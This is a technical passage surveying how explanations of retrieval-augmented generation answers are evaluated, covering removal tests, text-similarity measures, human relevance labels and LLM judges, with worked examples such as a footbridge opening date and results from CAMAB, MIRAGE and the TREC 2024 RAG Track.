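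$$\text{BARTScore}(y \to r) = \frac{1}{|r|} \sum_t \log p_{\text{BART}}(r_t \mid r_{<t}, y)$$

A good paraphrase should get a fairly high score even if it shares few words with the original. But a wrong year in a long answer lowers the probability of only a token or two, so averaging over all the tokens hides much of the effect.

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second must be true if the first is. Its training includes contradictions, so it is better suited to negations and changed facts. It also works in one direction at a time. "It opened in 1931 after two years of work" entails "It opened in 1931", but the reverse does not hold, so running the model both ways can distinguish an answer with added detail from one that changed its claim. (Paes and colleagues compared several such measures for their own explanation method, MExGen.)

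### Differences that matter and differences that don't

A similarity measure for removal tests should fall when the answer's meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. Embedding cosine similarity often stays high after a change in meaning and falls after a simple rewording.

"The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge did not open in 1931" contradict each other but share almost every word. According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), embedding models have trouble distinguishing such sentences because they learn to represent words by the contexts in which they appear, and a sentence and its negation appear in much the same contexts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence stating that extra funding "may be available" for grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original,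 while negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the harmless edit lowered the similarity more than reversing the meaning did. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports that a full reference answer also stayed highly similar to its negation.

Changed names and numbers cause the same trouble, as with "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1913". Marín collected correct answers to 212 questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false ones. The average cosine between the correct and false answers was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the embedding model. For false answers that a non-expert wrote from memory, it was between 0.72 and 0.92. One of the false answers explained a database command as splitting work across machines, when it actually groups rows by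 value. It had the vocabulary and structure of a correct answer, and only the content was wrong. These results are direct evidence about comparing one answer with another. If deleting a passage made the model replace a correct answer with a false one like these, the similarity could still be 0.96.

Harmless paraphrases cause the opposite error, a lower similarity score when the meaning hasn't changed. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "People first walked across it in 1931" give the same year in different words, and a model can switch from one to the other when an irrelevant passage is removed. Longer answers cause a related problem. If "1931" becomes "The footbridge opened in 1931 and is still in use", the cosine similarity and BERTScore precision will both fall, even though the answer still includes the year. BERTScore recall falls less because it measures only whether the original tokens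 have a match, but for the same reason it doesn't penalize false details the model has added. Asking for short answers in a fixed format reduces both problems.

The answer can also change even if the prompt stays the same. Models usually choose each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same four passages may produce "It opened in 1931" on one run and "The bridge dates from 1931" on the next. A researcher who generates only one answer before removing a passage and one after can't tell whether a difference comes from random sampling or from the removal.

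### Repeated generations and an unedited baseline

The remedy is to generate several answers from the full prompt and several from the shortened one. The answers to the full prompt will differ somewhat among themselves, and that gives a baseline. The effect of removing passage $i$ is then

$$\Delta_i = \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{full}, \text{full}) - \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{full}, \text{without } i),$$

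where the first term is the average similarity between two answers to the full prompt and the second is the average similarity between an answer to the full prompt and an answer to the shortened one. If answers to the full footbridge prompt have an average similarity of 0.93 to each other, and answers without passage D have an average similarity of 0.93 to them, D's effect is zero. Comparing single answers would have given D a dissimilarity of about 0.07.

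*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) adds a significance test. It pools the answers from both prompts, shuffles them into two groups many times, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. It must shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores, because each answer contributes to many scores. Five answers per prompt can be divided in 252 ways, but two per prompt can be divided in only six, so the p-value could not fall below 1/6 even if the answers changed completely. A non-significant result means only that the chosen similarity measure registered no shift, so if that measure barely responds to negation, the test won't detect a negated answer.

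Repetition accounts for random variation but not for a model's sensitivity to irrelevant edits. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender in each. The answer changed in 14.9% of cases, but it also changed in 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not clear evidence of gender bias. They also re-examined an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice from language models. When they used paraphrases of matching length as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

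For a removal test, the obvious counterpart is deleting an irrelevant passage of about the same length. In the footbridge prompt, the change in the answer after deleting D would be the baseline for the changes after deleting A and B. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) points out that removing text also shortens the prompt and shifts the position of everything after it. Comparing against D helps with both side effects.

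This multiplies the computation needed. With five answers for each of five prompts (the full one and four shortened ones), explaining a single answer takes 25 generations.

### When the probabilities change and the text does not

Researchers can avoid random variation by always having the model choose its most probable token, known as greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, any difference between the two answers must come from a difference in the model's probabilities. Faizan and Alharthi put a number on this. If the model gives its chosen token a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, then at the first token where the answers differ,

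$$D_{KL} \geq 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon\right)^2.$$

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the model is at least 90% confident, the bound is 0.32.

An unchanged answer doesn't show that the deleted passage had no influence. Suppose deleting a passage lowers the probability of "1931" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of "1913" from 0.1 to 0.4. The divergence is about 0.23 (the paper reports 0.092 for the same numbers), but the model still writes "1931".

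Even a changed answer is weaker evidence of a passage's influence than it seems. Faizan and Alharthi measure influence mainly by how few words the answers with and without a passage share, with a smaller contribution from changes in the citations. In their example, a small Qwen model received ten passages and was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly identified both men as American and cited the two right passages. The removal test then labelled seven uncited passages influential and one of the cited passages weak.

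Those labels are hard to accept. The average influence score over the ten passages was 0.97, and no score can be higher than 1, so even the lowest must have been at least about 0.65. Removing the "weak" passage therefore changed more than half of the words. If nearly every deletion produces an almost entirely new text, the most likely explanation is that the wording is unstable. The threshold is also a problem. It is normally the median of the scores for the same question, so about half of the passages will count as influential however large their effects are.

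### CAMAB: two measures for the same explanations

When researchers have both text similarity scores and probabilities, they can check whether the scores can stand in for the probabilities. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) provides the data for such a check. Its explanation method, CAMAB, treats choosing which sentences to keep as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. CAMAB keeps an estimate of each sentence's weight and of how uncertain that estimate is. In every round, it draws a plausible weight for each sentence, keeps the sentences with positive draws, measures the average log-probability per token of the original answer, and updates its estimates. It therefore runs more tests on sentences that seem to matter, whereas ContextCite chooses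 which sentences to remove at random.

CAMAB needs token probabilities, and Pan and colleagues leave a text-only version for future work. They use text similarity only to grade the explanations. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scored sentences, then measured the top-k drop (per token) and the BERTScore between the original answer and a regenerated one. A good explanation should produce a large drop and a low BERTScore. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, TyDi QA and news summaries from CNN/DailyMail, allowing each method up to 40 calls to the model. The paper reports 10,000 examples per dataset in one place and 1,000 in another.

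These are the results on HotpotQA after deleting the single highest-scored sentence:

| Method | Llama: drop | Llama: BERTScore | Qwen: drop | Qwen: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMAB | 0.521 | 0.509 | 0.650 | 0.486 |
| SHAP | 0.475 | 0.562 | 0.628 | 0.504 |
| ContextCite | 0.429 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.490 |
| Random scores | 0.024 | 0.803 | 0.041 | 0.782 |

With Llama, both measures give the same order for the three methods. With Qwen, SHAP is second on the drop, while ContextCite is second on BERTScore. Across all 18 combinations of dataset, model and number of deleted sentences, the two measures give the same full order in 13 and different orders in four, all with Qwen. In the remaining combination, two methods tie on the drop.

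The disagreements mostly involve small gaps. On HotpotQA with Qwen, ContextCite's lead over SHAP on BERTScore is between 0.001 and 0.014. With a budget of 100 calls on Llama, CAMAB and SHAP are close, and the winner depends on the measure. After three deletions, SHAP has the larger drop (0.704 against 0.693), but CAMAB has the lower BERTScore (0.429 against 0.440). Pan and colleagues give no margins of error, so these reversals could be noise. They also ran ContextCite on their own hardware and the other methods through commercial services, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences. BERTScore seems good enough to separate a strong method from a clearly weaker one, but not to rank two that are close.

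The row for random scores shows why. Deleting a random sentence from a HotpotQA prompt hardly affects Llama's probabilities, with a drop of 0.024, about 5% of the drop with CAMAB. But BERTScore falls from 1, the value for identical answers, to 0.803. This fall is 40% as large as the one after deleting CAMAB's top sentence. Much of the fall in BERTScore would therefore happen after almost any deletion, and some of it might happen with no deletion.

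### Comparing the answer with the passages

Answer-to-passage comparison avoids the cost of regeneration. Renumics' *Explaining LLMs for RAG and Summarization*, a company blog post, describes a simple version. The program splits the input and the answer into sentences, calculates the similarity of every pair, and normalises the scores with a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

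$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the answer "The bridge opened in 1931" has similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to passages A, B, C and D. Their shares are 0.33, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15. The order is sensible, and the method is a reasonable way to find passages that a reader might want to check. It fails as an explanation of the model because the calculation never involves the model that wrote the answer. The shares are the same in case 1, where the model needed the passages, and in case 2, where it could give the year without them. Since the shares must add up to 1, the passages get full credit even when the model did not use them. The Renumics post proposes a separate similarity model because explaining the language model directly had proved intractable.

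Other tools use the highest similarity between the answer and any passage to flag unsupported answers, often under the name of "faithfulness" or "groundedness". Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested how well this works. The basic score is

$$S = 1 - \max_{d} \cos\big(\phi(r), \phi(d)\big),$$

where $\phi(r)$ and $\phi(d)$ are the embeddings of the answer and a retrieved document. Sinha combined it with an entailment score and a token-matching score, and set the threshold so that the detector would catch about 95% of unsupported answers. What matters then is how many supported answers it flags by mistake.

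When the unsupported answers were answers to other questions, the detector flagged no supported ones. On HaluEval, whose false answers ChatGPT wrote, it flagged every supported answer. It flagged 88% of them on RAGTruth, which contains errors by several models, and 50% on biographies by GPT-3. Flagging 95% of answers at random would also flag 95% of the supported ones, so the results on HaluEval and RAGTruth are about as bad as guessing. Two of the samples are small, since RAGTruth contributed only 65 supported answers and only about 8% of the 238 biographies were free of errors. On HaluEval, cosine similarity alone and a single entailment model also flagged every supported answer, while a combination of two entailment models flagged 57%.

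Marín got a seemingly opposite result on HaluEval. Cosine similarity separated correct from false answers with an AUROC of 0.941, which is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random false one. However, Marín compared the answer with the question, while Sinha compared it with the document. Marín also doubts that the figure would hold in real use, because ChatGPT was instructed to write the false answers and such text has recognisable traces. On TruthfulQA, where the false answers are common misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.365, which is worse than guessing, because the misconceptions were closer to the question than the correct answers were.

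None of these error rates apply to RAG-Ex or other removal tests, which compare two answers. They also concern support and not use.

### Borrowing another model's probabilities

When a model returns only text, a second model whose probabilities are available can score the answer with and without each passage. This requires no regenerated answers and no similarity measure. Bouke used six open models, none of which had written the answers, to find unsupported sentences, on the assumption that a sentence with no basis in the passages loses little probability when they are removed. On RAGTruth, the AUROC was between 0.717 and 0.745 depending on the scoring model, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

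The scoring model may explain the original model poorly because the two may have learned different facts. If the model that wrote "1931" had learned the year in training and the scoring model had not, deleting A and B would cause a large drop, and the explanation would credit passages that the first model didn't need. Using a smaller model from the same family, as in AttriBoT, reduces this risk, but smaller models usually retain fewer facts. Bouke found the signal weakest on questions with short answers, which the scoring model could often answer without the passages.

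## Comparing explanations with what people mark as relevant

Explanations can also be checked without running any model. People read the question and the retrieved passages and mark the parts they consider relevant, and researchers check whether the explanation picks out the same text. The score is easy to understand and takes almost no computation once the marks exist. But people can only judge the text in front of them, which doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer.

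### From marks to a score

Annotators usually see the question and the passages, and often the model's answer as well. Depending on the dataset, they mark whole passages, sentences or single words. For the XOR-AttriQA dataset, Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023, *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*) hired speakers of Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu and showed them a question, an answer and one retrieved passage at a time. Three raters answered "Is the answer attributed to the passage?" and the majority vote became the label. Agreement with the majority ranged from 86.0% in Japanese to 91.9% in Bengali. These figures should be read against a minimum of 67%, because at least two of three raters always agree with the majority on a yes-or-no question.

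Write $M$ for the set of passages that people marked and $E$ for the set that the explanation names. Then

$$P = \frac{|E \cap M|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \frac{|E \cap M|}{|M|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the passages an explanation names that people also marked, and recall $R$ is the share of the marked passages that the explanation names. Suppose an annotator marks A and B in the footbridge prompt and an explanation names A, B and C. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If the annotator had stopped reading after A, the same explanation would have a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5.

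To compare highlighted words, DeYoung and colleagues divide the number of tokens two highlights share by the number in at least one of them, and count a match above 0.5. If the annotator marks "opened in 1931" and the explanation highlights "bridge opened in 1931", the overlap is 3/4, so they match. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because the one extra word would make this a complete miss.

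When an explanation gives every token a score, researchers can compare the whole ranking with the tokens people marked. They gradually lower a cut-off through the scores, calculate precision and recall at each step, and take the area under the resulting curve (AUPRC). If the tokens are ranked A, C, B, D and people marked A and B, precision is 1 when the cut-off reaches A and 2/3 when it reaches B, for an average of 0.83. Random scores have an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of the text that people marked. On long articles about clinical trials, where annotators marked little more than 1% of the text, this baseline was 0.014.

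### Relevance, support and use

Depending on their instructions, annotators may mark what is relevant to the question, what supports the answer, or what they think the model used, and the labels can differ in each case. Suppose the model misreads passage B and answers "1913". Passages A and B are relevant to the question, no passage supports the answer, and the model used B. An annotator could work out the first two facts by reading the passages but would have to guess the third, because the model would have given the same answer if it had misread A.

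Good annotation instructions separate relevance from support. In *ragR* (2026), a software package for building and assessing RAG systems, annotators decided whether each passage was useful for answering the question, and separately whether the passages supported each statement in the answer. They had to mark a statement as unsupported if accepting it required knowledge from outside the supplied text.

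People can agree closely on support. For *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts independently scored how well the retrieved text supported 50 answers, and their scores had a correlation of 0.96. (Support labels also serve to test LLM judges, as in the work of Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*.)

There is much less reason to trust people's guesses about what a model used. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 participants guessed a classifier's predictions on reviews and then edited the reviews to lower its confidence. Each participant saw the model's predictions for about 225 different inputs, but none of the explanations they received helped them predict its output. Some explanations did help them lower its confidence, so people can learn something about a model by experimenting with it. But an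 annotator who labels a RAG answer normally cannot experiment and has only one answer to judge from.

### The RAG-Ex user studies

Sudhi and colleagues asked users to annotate the parts of the prompt that they "believed were significant" for generating the answer. Comparing those annotations with the parts that RAG-Ex scored highest gave the F1 of 76.9%. This comes closest to asking users what the model used, but they could not observe that, so many probably marked what they would have used themselves.

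Counting the question may also inflate the score. Sudhi and colleagues describe the most relevant parts of the input as the question and the part of the context that contains the answer. Almost any user would mark the question, and deleting it from the prompt will almost always change the answer. If a user marks the question and passage A, an explanation that names the question and passage D still gets an F1 of 50%, even though it names the wrong passage.

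In another study, users rated explanations for completeness and correctness. RAG-Ex scored 3.42 and 3.45, while a method that uses the model's internals scored 3.98 and 4.04. The abstract of the 2024 paper by Sudhi and colleagues calls this kind of performance "almost on-par", which seems generous for gaps of 0.56 and 0.59. Their 2025 paper doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to say how much of the gap could be chance. It also omits the full instructions, so it is unclear what "correct" meant to the users. The users had no way to check an explanation against the model, so a high rating can only mean that the explanation looked right to them.

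Ratings on a scale are also a fairly weak measure. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* that people judge RAG answers more reliably when they compare two side by side than when they rate each one alone. The same may well be true of explanations.

Sudhi and colleagues also found that models answered more accurately when RAG-Ex's explanations were closer to what users expected. They suggest that a model is more likely to answer correctly when it uses the right part of the context. This result is consistent with the explanations reflecting what the model used. However, a method that only matched the answer to the passages could produce the same pattern, since correct answers tend to resemble the passages that contain them.

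### MIRAGE and human answer attributions

MIRAGE, a method from 2024, uses the model's internals to produce citations. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed it in two steps. It first looks for the answer tokens that depended on the retrieved text. For each token $y_i$, it compares the model's probability distribution with the passages in the prompt and without them:

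$$m_i = D_{KL}\big(P^{\,i}_{\text{with}} \,\|\, P^{\,i}_{\text{without}}\big)$$

A token counts as context-sensitive if $m_i$ is at or above a threshold. MIRAGE then finds the token $y_i'$ that the model would have produced at that point without the passages, and scores every token $c_j$ in the passages by how strongly it affects the difference between the two probabilities:

$$a_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{c_j}\big(p(y_i) - p(y_i')\big) \big\rVert$$

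The gradient $\nabla_{c_j}$ measures how much the difference would change if the vector for $c_j$ changed slightly. MIRAGE keeps the three highest-scoring tokens, or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them.

Qi and colleagues compared these citations with the labels in XOR-AttriQA. They kept only the examples where the model, given all the retrieved passages, reproduced the exact answer the raters had seen. This was sensible because a model's internals can't explain an answer it wouldn't have written. The filter left 1,144 of 4,720 test examples, plus 142 for setting the threshold. The table gives the average agreement with the human labels across the five languages, using the top 5% of tokens for MIRAGE.

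| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| MIRAGE, threshold tuned on human labels | 86.7% |
| MIRAGE, threshold set from the answer alone | 83.4% |
| Entailment model, text translated into English | 84.2% |
| Entailment model, original languages | 68.0% |

The entailment model reads the passage and the answer without using the model that wrote the answer, yet it scores about as well as MIRAGE when everything is in English. Agreement of around 85% therefore can't show that a method has found what the answering model used. This is unsurprising, because the raters judged whether the passage supported the answer. Tuning the threshold raised MIRAGE's agreement by 3.3 points by fitting the citations to those judgements, which is no reason to think the citations became more faithful. Qi and colleagues describe the comparison as a test of plausibility.

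The percentages also need to be compared with how often the right label is "no". In the full Japanese data, the top-ranked passage supported the answer only 11.8% of the time, so a method that never cited that passage would agree with the raters in 88.2% of cases. MIRAGE's best figure for Japanese, 91.4%, is only 3.2 points higher, although the balance may be different in the subset that Qi and colleagues used.

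The untuned threshold is the average of the answer's $m_i$ values plus one standard deviation. A one-token answer always passes, because its single $m_i$ value equals the average and the standard deviation is zero. If "1931" is a single token, MIRAGE will therefore cite a passage in case 2 even if the passages had no effect on the model.

The wrong explanation can even get the higher agreement score, as an example from Qi and colleagues suggests. Asked how a library bar code sets off an alarm, a model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. According to one of the retrieved documents, entering a code stops a siren that has already gone off. The model's own citation and the entailment model both pointed to this document, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count MIRAGE as correct because the document doesn't support the claim about prevention. But the model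 very likely took the keypad and the code from that document and misstated its content. If so, the explanation that cites the document is the faithful one. Deleting the document and measuring the probability of the sentence again would test this directly.

### What annotators leave out and what they add

Annotators often stop once they have found enough evidence to answer the question, so they may leave other relevant passages unmarked. An explanation that highlights this unmarked evidence loses precision even though the evidence is relevant. DeYoung and colleagues had people go back over some of their datasets and mark all the evidence. In validation data from the clinical trial articles, the marked share of the text rose from 1.38% to 4.47%. In film reviews it rose from 7.45% to 19.10%. Exhaustive marking is slow, though. Medical professionals took an average of 31 minutes per article,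 at about $13 each.

Background knowledge also affects the labels. In one XOR-AttriQA item, the question is how many countries there are in the United States, the answer is "50", and the passage describes a country composed of 50 states. English-speaking raters accepted the passage as support, but Telugu-speaking raters rejected a translated version. Muller and colleagues suspect that people familiar with American states read the question more loosely.

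Knowledge can also make an annotator stricter. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) gives the example of an answer saying that England last reached the World Cup quarterfinals in 1990. The cited text mentions a semifinal in 1990 and fourth place in 2018. Someone who doesn't follow football might accept the answer, but a fan will know that a team can't finish fourth without playing in a quarterfinal and will see that the text contradicts the answer.

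People also tend to mark short phrases that make sense to a reader. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the average highlight is under two tokens long. A model may rely on punctuation or on words scattered across a passage, and an accurate explanation of this will match such highlights poorly. Annotators were also instructed to highlight words only in the second sentence of a pair when the first neither implied nor contradicted it. If a model relied on the first sentence of such a pair, a faithful explanation could not score well.

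Partial relevance causes disagreement, since reasonable people could differ on whether a passage like C, which gives no opening date, helps. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators rated a RAG system on scales from 1 to 5. Their agreement was only moderate for the relevance of the answers (0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and for the quality of the retrieved text (0.60). Majority voting hides such disagreement because a passage marked by two of three people gets the same label as one marked by all three.

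Ratings of support in the same study averaged 4.78 out of 5, which left hardly any variation to measure. Labels like these are little help in telling a good explanation method from a bad one.

### Whether the marked text is enough for a model

If the text people mark as relevant is a good proxy for what a model uses, the model should make the same prediction from the marked text alone and a different prediction when that text is removed. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this for text classifiers on six datasets in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They used versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that run from 0 to 1, with sufficiency reversed so that higher scores are better on both measures.

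Human marks often scored poorly as explanations of model predictions. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model tested, comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5. Sufficiency was lower for RoBERTa than for much simpler models on five of the six datasets, so the marks did not explain the predictions of a more accurate model any better.

Two examples show how this happens. One claim stated that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator's highlight left out the album's title, which a person who had just read the passage would not need. The model lost nearly all its confidence when given only the highlighted words, and sufficiency was 0.005. In the other example, a comment contained two personal attacks and the annotator marked one. Removing the marked attack barely changed the prediction (a comprehensiveness of 0.001) because the other attack was still there.

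Some of these low scores may come from the model's reaction to clipped text, a problem that also affects other removal tests. Carton and colleagues therefore also trained models on the marked text alone. When tested on marked text, these models were more accurate than models trained on full texts on four of the six datasets. On three of those four, they were also more accurate than models both trained and tested on full texts. So the marked text often contains the information needed for the task, even where a model trained on full texts does not use it as people would expect. Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales "may not be simply treated as gold standard".

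An explanation can also agree closely with human labels when the tokens it highlights have no measurable influence on the model. On the clinical trial articles, DeYoung and colleagues found an AUPRC of 0.506 for attention weights, compared with 0.014 for random scores. But deleting the tokens with the highest attention weights changed the model's confidence no more than deleting random tokens (comprehensiveness of −0.002 and −0.001, respectively). The model was weak, so this is an extreme case.

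Conversely, faithful explanations can score poorly against human labels. DeYoung and colleagues also tested a system in which one part selects words and another makes the prediction from those words alone. They regard its explanations as faithful by construction. On film reviews, a version trained without human highlights predicted well, with an F1 of 0.920, but its F1 for matching people's highlights was 0.012 by the overlap rule and 0.322 token by token.

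### When human labels are the right standard

Human labels measure the right thing when the reader wants to check an answer. Someone who doubts that the bridge opened in 1931 needs a passage that gives the date, and an explanation that points to A lets them verify it in seconds. Leaving out B does no harm here, and it matters little whether the model got the year from A or from its training, as long as nobody presents the highlight as an account of how the model works. Labels that mark whether a passage supports the answer suit this purpose best, but they apply only to that answer, so a new model's answers need new labels. Labels that mark relevance to the question can be reused with any model that receives the same passages.

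Agreement with human labels is also evidence of faithfulness when the answer could only have come from the marked passage. To arrange this, researchers can ask the model each question without any passages, keep the questions it gets wrong, and then keep only those for which a single passage states the answer. In case 1, if B is removed from the prompt, the year must have come from A unless the model guessed. The marked passage is then also the true source, so an explanation that names C is wrong by either standard. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the same idea with their planted instructions, as did Sun and colleagues with the passage about Ankara.

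Ordinary questions often don't meet these conditions. Muller and colleagues measured how many of the answers that exactly matched the reference answer were supported by at least one passage given to the model, and found 93.1% in Telugu but only 53.1% in Japanese. They suggest that the model may have produced the rest from memory. Those answers have no supporting passage for an explanation to match, so recall is zero divided by zero, and an explanation that names no passage may be the faithful one.

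## Asking a language model to judge

Human annotators have to label support again for every new answer, so a popular alternative is to use an LLM judge. Changing the standard then only takes a new prompt. Like human annotators, though, the judge works from the text, which often doesn't show where the answer came from.

### Grading an answer claim by claim

Ragas, the toolkit by Es and colleagues, is a typical example. It splits the answer into short statements, prompts the judge for a brief explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on each one, and reports the share that the retrieved text supports. Suppose a model answers the footbridge question with "The bridge opened in 1931, has ornamental ironwork and cost £400". The judge finds the year in passages A and B, and the ironwork in C, but no passage gives the cost, so the score is 2/3.

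The score also depends on how the judge splits the answer. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) divides a false sentence saying Einstein was born in "Barcelona Spain, 1879" into three statements about the country, the city and the year. If a passage confirms only the year, the score is 1/3. A judge that kept the city and country together would give the same sentence 1/2.

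Es and colleagues tested Ragas on 50 questions about events from 2022 onwards. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once with the introduction of a Wikipedia page and once without it, and two annotators chose the answer that was more faithful to the page. Ragas matched the annotators' choice 95% of the time. Agreement was 72% when ChatGPT was asked for a single score from 0 to 10, and 54% when it was asked to pick the better answer directly, close to the 50% expected by chance.

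Checking claims one by one helped, but the test was easy. Ispas and colleagues report that a simple measure of word overlap reaches 96% on the same questions. They also list the 95% for Ragas as a best case, which counts a tie between the two answers as a success.

Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, compared metrics from four software packages with human ratings of whole answers to 96 questions about a telecommunications business. The faithfulness and hallucination metrics correlated only weakly with the ratings. This is expected, because these metrics don't compare the answer with a correct one, and an answer can match a retrieved passage that is wrong or irrelevant.

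Brabant also explains that a metric can correlate highly with the ratings and still be useless for comparing systems. A metric that measured only the difficulty of the question would correlate with the ratings, because easy questions tend to get better answers, but it would give every system the same score. Comparing two answers to the same question, as Es and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

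### Grading an explanation

To grade a citation, the researcher replaces the full retrieved text in the prompt with the cited passage. The prompt in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* contains one answer sentence and one passage. It suggests checking whether the sentence would be accurate if it began with "according to the citation", and it allows three replies: full support, partial support or no support.

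*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) uses a panel of three GPT-4o judges, instructed to act as a balanced evaluator, a detail-focused critic and a mediator. They discuss each citation for up to two rounds and then vote. A citation passes if it supports at least one fact in the relevant part of the answer, so passage A would pass for the sentence with the unsupported £400. Under the TREC prompt, the same passage should be rated as only partial support. The three judges will probably share many errors because they are copies of one model and read each other's comments, so their vote is weaker evidence than a vote by independent judges.

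If the explanation consists of scores, the prompt can list them and ask whether they are reasonable. If A and B each score one half, the judge can again check support by confirming that A and B state the year and that C and D do not.

None of these prompts contains information about how the model produced the answer. In the footbridge example, the judge can receive the same prompt in cases 1 and 2, which gives it no basis for different verdicts. Adding the question "Did the model use this passage?" would only produce a guess. A researcher could add the results of a removal test to the prompt, but the evidence would then come from that test, not from the judge.

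### The TREC 2024 comparison

LLM judges may still be good at the narrower task of grading support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* compares GPT-4o with trained human assessors on 45 submissions and 36 topics from Bing search logs. The assessors made 10,907 judgements, reading only the first passage cited for each sentence so that they could cover more topics. They labelled 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and for the other 14 they saw its label before choosing their own.

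| Label | Assessors, from scratch | GPT-4o, same pairs | Assessors, shown GPT-4o's label | GPT-4o, same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% | 44% | 49% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% | 26% | 32% |
| No support | 35% | 18% | 31% | 19% |

When the assessors labeled from scratch, they and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of the pairs. Given the label frequencies in the table, they would agree on about 34% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore about 0.33. In the most common disagreement the researchers describe, GPT-4o chose partial support and the assessor chose no support. This happened for 15.1% of all pairs.

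The two agreed much better on the ranking of systems. The researchers gave full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0, and averaged these weights for each system. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. Tau was above 0.79 in both conditions. With 45 systems there are 990 pairs, so the two rankings disagreed on roughly 100 pairs at most.

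A judge can be wrong about many sentences and still rank systems well, because errors in both directions partly cancel out over hundreds of sentences. Being equally lenient with every system also leaves the ranking unchanged. GPT-4o is therefore more useful for comparing systems than for checking whether a particular citation is sound.

When the assessors saw GPT-4o's labels, exact agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion. An assessor who is undecided between partial and no support may accept GPT-4o's label. The largest disagreements, pairs that GPT-4o marked as full support and the assessor marked as none, rose slightly from 5.9% to 6.3%, so the extra agreement came from milder differences, where a suggestion is easiest to accept.

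The two conditions also used different topics, and the 14 topics may have been easier. Measuring anchoring properly would require people to label the same pairs with and without suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong.

### Who was right when they disagreed

The researchers then drew a random sample of about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in total, and had another person judge them without seeing the earlier labels. In the first condition, this independent judge agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the sampled pairs and with the original assessor on 31%. All three chose different labels for the remaining 18%. In the second condition, the judge agreed with GPT-4o on 52% and with the assessor on 37%.

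It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4o is more accurate than trained people, but disputed cases can't give anyone's overall accuracy. Suppose that the independent judge was always right, and let $a$ be the share of correct labels among the 56% on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed. Then, roughly,

$$\text{GPT-4o: } 0.56a + 0.44 \times 0.51, \qquad \text{assessors: } 0.56a + 0.44 \times 0.31.$$

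If every agreed label was correct, GPT-4o's accuracy was 78% and the assessors' was 70%. If only 80% of them were correct, the figures fall to 67% and 58%. Nobody re-checked the agreed labels, so the share that were correct, $a$, is unknown. The gap of about nine points doesn't depend on $a$, but it relies on the judgments of one person, who marked half of the disputed pairs as full support and may have been a more generous reader.

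A second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, labelled the disputed pairs. In the first condition, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Both models chose partial support for about half of the pairs, so they may well be lenient in the same way. Agreement between two language models is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

GPT-4o and the human judges made different errors. GPT-4o confused related terms, such as police and security specialists. It sometimes marked a sentence as fully supported because it missed an unsupported detail at the end. It also marked sentences as partially supported by passages that shared only their theme.

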